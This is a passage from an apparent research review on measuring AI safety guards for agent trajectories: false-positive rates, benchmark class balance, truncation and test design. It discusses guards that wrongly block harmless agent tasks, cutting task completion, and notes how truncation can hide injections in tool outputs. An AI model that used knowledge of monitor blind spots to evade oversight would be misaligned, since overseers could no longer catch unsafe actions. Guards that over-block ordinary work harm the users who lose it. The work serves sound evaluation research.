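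ATBench does include long harmless trajectories by its own standard. Li and colleagues built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, and in some cases placed the cause of a failure several turns before its effect. They also examined long-context cases separately. However, Qwen3-235B generated the trajectories, including the tool outputs. People rated the trajectories' realism at 4.09 out of 5 on average, and training on similar data improved a small model's judgements of real agent records in R-Judge. Li and colleagues still caution against treating the trajectories as equivalent to records of deployed agents.

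Most classifiers do worse on ATBench than on the shorter R-Judge. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 69.0% on ATBench and 90.8% on R-Judge, while AgentDoG, a guard trained on trajectories, scored 64.0% and 91.8%. Length is a possible cause, but ATBench also has many more tools and less obvious risks.

Newer work often builds on ATBench. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) applies its generator to two more agent systems. *UniGuard* (2026) describes another guard tested on ATBench. If the generator's tool outputs are unusually short or tidy, several evaluations will share that weakness.

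Researchers sometimes shorten the records as well. *RePolicy* (2026) tests guards on 7,369 recorded trajectories. If a guard has an input limit, the test keeps the beginning and end of an over-long field and replaces the middle with a marker. This preserves the user's request and the final action, but it can delete an injection in a tool output while the trajectory keeps its "unsafe" label. The test then counts a miss against the guard for evidence it never received. In other trajectories, the cut removes only harmless filler and makes the task easier. An overall score mixes these cases with real failures of judgement.

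### Which false alarms count

A "safe" label on a trajectory may describe only the agent's conduct. In one ATBench case, a user asks for a trading signal for Tesla's shares and adds an instruction to announce falsely that the company is under investigation for fraud. The agent ignores the instruction and publishes only the verified signal, so ATBench labels the trajectory safe. An injection detector that flagged the user's message would arguably be right, but a test that used this label would count the flag as a false alarm.

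Zheng and colleagues' guard reports separately whether the text contains a source of risk and whether the agent acted unsafely. The same separation would help in tests of simpler classifiers. Without it, the "safe" half of an agent benchmark mixes ordinary work with failed attacks, which makes a false-positive rate for the whole half hard to interpret.

The benchmarks may still underrepresent ordinary work. Zheng and colleagues read all 307 of their guard's false positives and found that 134 involved legitimate uses of sensitive tools. They write that such uses are "largely absent from existing benchmarks". A company whose agent routinely issues refunds could therefore see many more false alarms than results on these benchmarks suggest.

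### Scores that hide false alarms

Li and colleagues report precision and recall but not false-positive rates. Their counts of safe and unsafe trajectories make it possible to calculate the missing rates:

FPR = (497/503) · recall · (1/precision − 1)

| Classifier | Recall | F1 | FPR, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 76.7% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 75.0% | 23% |
| AgentDoG | 88.9% | 71.1% | 61% |
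| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.8% | 7.3% | About 1% |
| A program that flags everything | 100% | 66.4% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly the same F1, but GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged almost twice as many safe trajectories. Because half the inputs are unsafe, a program that flags everything (last row) gets a higher F1 than Llama 3.1. If only 1 trajectory in 1,000 were unsafe, that program's F1 would be 0.2%, and about 0.15% of AgentDoG's flags would be correct.

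Near-even splits between safe and unsafe cases are common. *UniGuard* describes multi-agent records with 540 safe and 498 unsafe cases across seven types of failure. ToxicChat is an exception, with 7% toxic prompts, but Artificial Analysis gives it the same weight as two sets with 44% unsafe prompts. A program that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 13% on ToxicChat and an average of 45% over the three sets. Besides its headline score, Artificial Analysis reports recall and the share of safe prompts allowed, so readers can see how often a classifier misses unsafe prompts and how often it flags safe ones.

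When injections drop from one input in ten to one in 1,000, the precision of Shire and Kim's DeBERTa falls from 89% to 7%. This calculation uses the low error rate from the main test. If real traffic contains many JSON records and the detector treats them as it treated the altered prompts, precision will be even lower.

Several evaluations report false positives separately. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe trajectory as a false alarm if the guard intervenes at any step, which is the rate that matters when one intervention can stop a task. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) gives separate rates for two checks on agents that act in a physical setting. Llama Guard flagged 2.7% of harmless cases at the perception stage and 18.4% when it later checked the agent's plan. The rate probably rose because plans contain concrete action verbs that sound dangerous out of context,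 though plans also differ from the earlier inputs in other ways. An average over both checks would have hidden this difference.

Zheng and colleagues mostly report accuracy and F1, but one comparison gives accuracy on safe and unsafe cases separately. In that comparison, their guard wrongly flagged 21.6% of safe cases. In another analysis, AgentDoG wrongly flagged 73.5% of safe cases. TS-Guard, a guard for individual tool calls, wrongly flagged only 5.6% but missed a quarter of the unsafe cases.

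### A minimal test

A modest test could fill most of these gaps. It needs a few hundred short texts with reliable labels, some harmful and some harmless, and several versions of each:

| Version of the same text | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| On its own | The starting score |
| In a short JSON record | The effect of format, with little added length |
| In the same record with more harmless fields, up to 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens | The effect of length in machine-written text |
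| In ordinary prose of the same three lengths | Whether boilerplate matters more than other filler |

The harmless texts measure score inflation and the harmful ones measure dilution. Each text is compared with itself across records, so a difference in subject can't explain a change in the verdict. Suppose 500 harmless texts go from the short record to the 8,000-token one, and the classifier starts flagging 30 of them and stops flagging 5. The FPR then rises by 5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points.

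The test also needs harmless records that nobody wrote for it, such as the outputs of real tools or of replayed tool calls, which Liu used. If every harmless example is written for the benchmark, a classifier can appear fixed while it still flags many other harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim added 419 harmless, security-related examples to their DeBERTa's training data, its FPR fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on similar examples written for the benchmark, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections.

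The number of harmless records limits how low an FPR the test can establish. If a classifier raises no false alarms on *n* independent inputs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR is roughly 3/*n*. Zero false alarms on ATBench's 503 safe trajectories would therefore show only that the FPR is below about 0.6%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires about 3,000 inputs from many different templates, because 3,000 copies of one order record provide little more information than a single copy.

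An evaluator should report recall and FPR in separate columns for each length band, using a threshold chosen beforehand on short text. A second set of results, with the threshold adjusted for each band, would show how much of the performance loss an operator could recover by adjusting it. The evaluator should measure length with each classifier's own tokeniser and report how many inputs were truncated and how many outputs contained no verdict. If the evaluator cuts the middle out of long records, that step should count as part of the system under test, since an operator would have to do the same.

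For agents, the main false-positive rate should be the share of harmless tasks with at least one false alarm, as in *DreamGuard*. The rate per tool output and the number of outputs per task help explain it. Task completion is also useful to measure, because some agents recover from a false alarm. An agent completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks with Zheng and colleagues' guard and 89.7% without a guard. On AgentHarm's harmless tasks, the same guard lowered completion from 70.9% to 52.8%, and another guard, ShieldAgent, lowered it to 18.7%.

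A prompted judge's scores can also depend on how its instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave the same judge model 12 differently worded sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The share of one model's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Li and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's accuracy on ATBench at 73.7%, while Zheng and colleagues, using different instructions, measured it at 65.9%. An effect of length could easily be smaller than either gap, so the evaluator should use identical instructions at every length and publish them in full.
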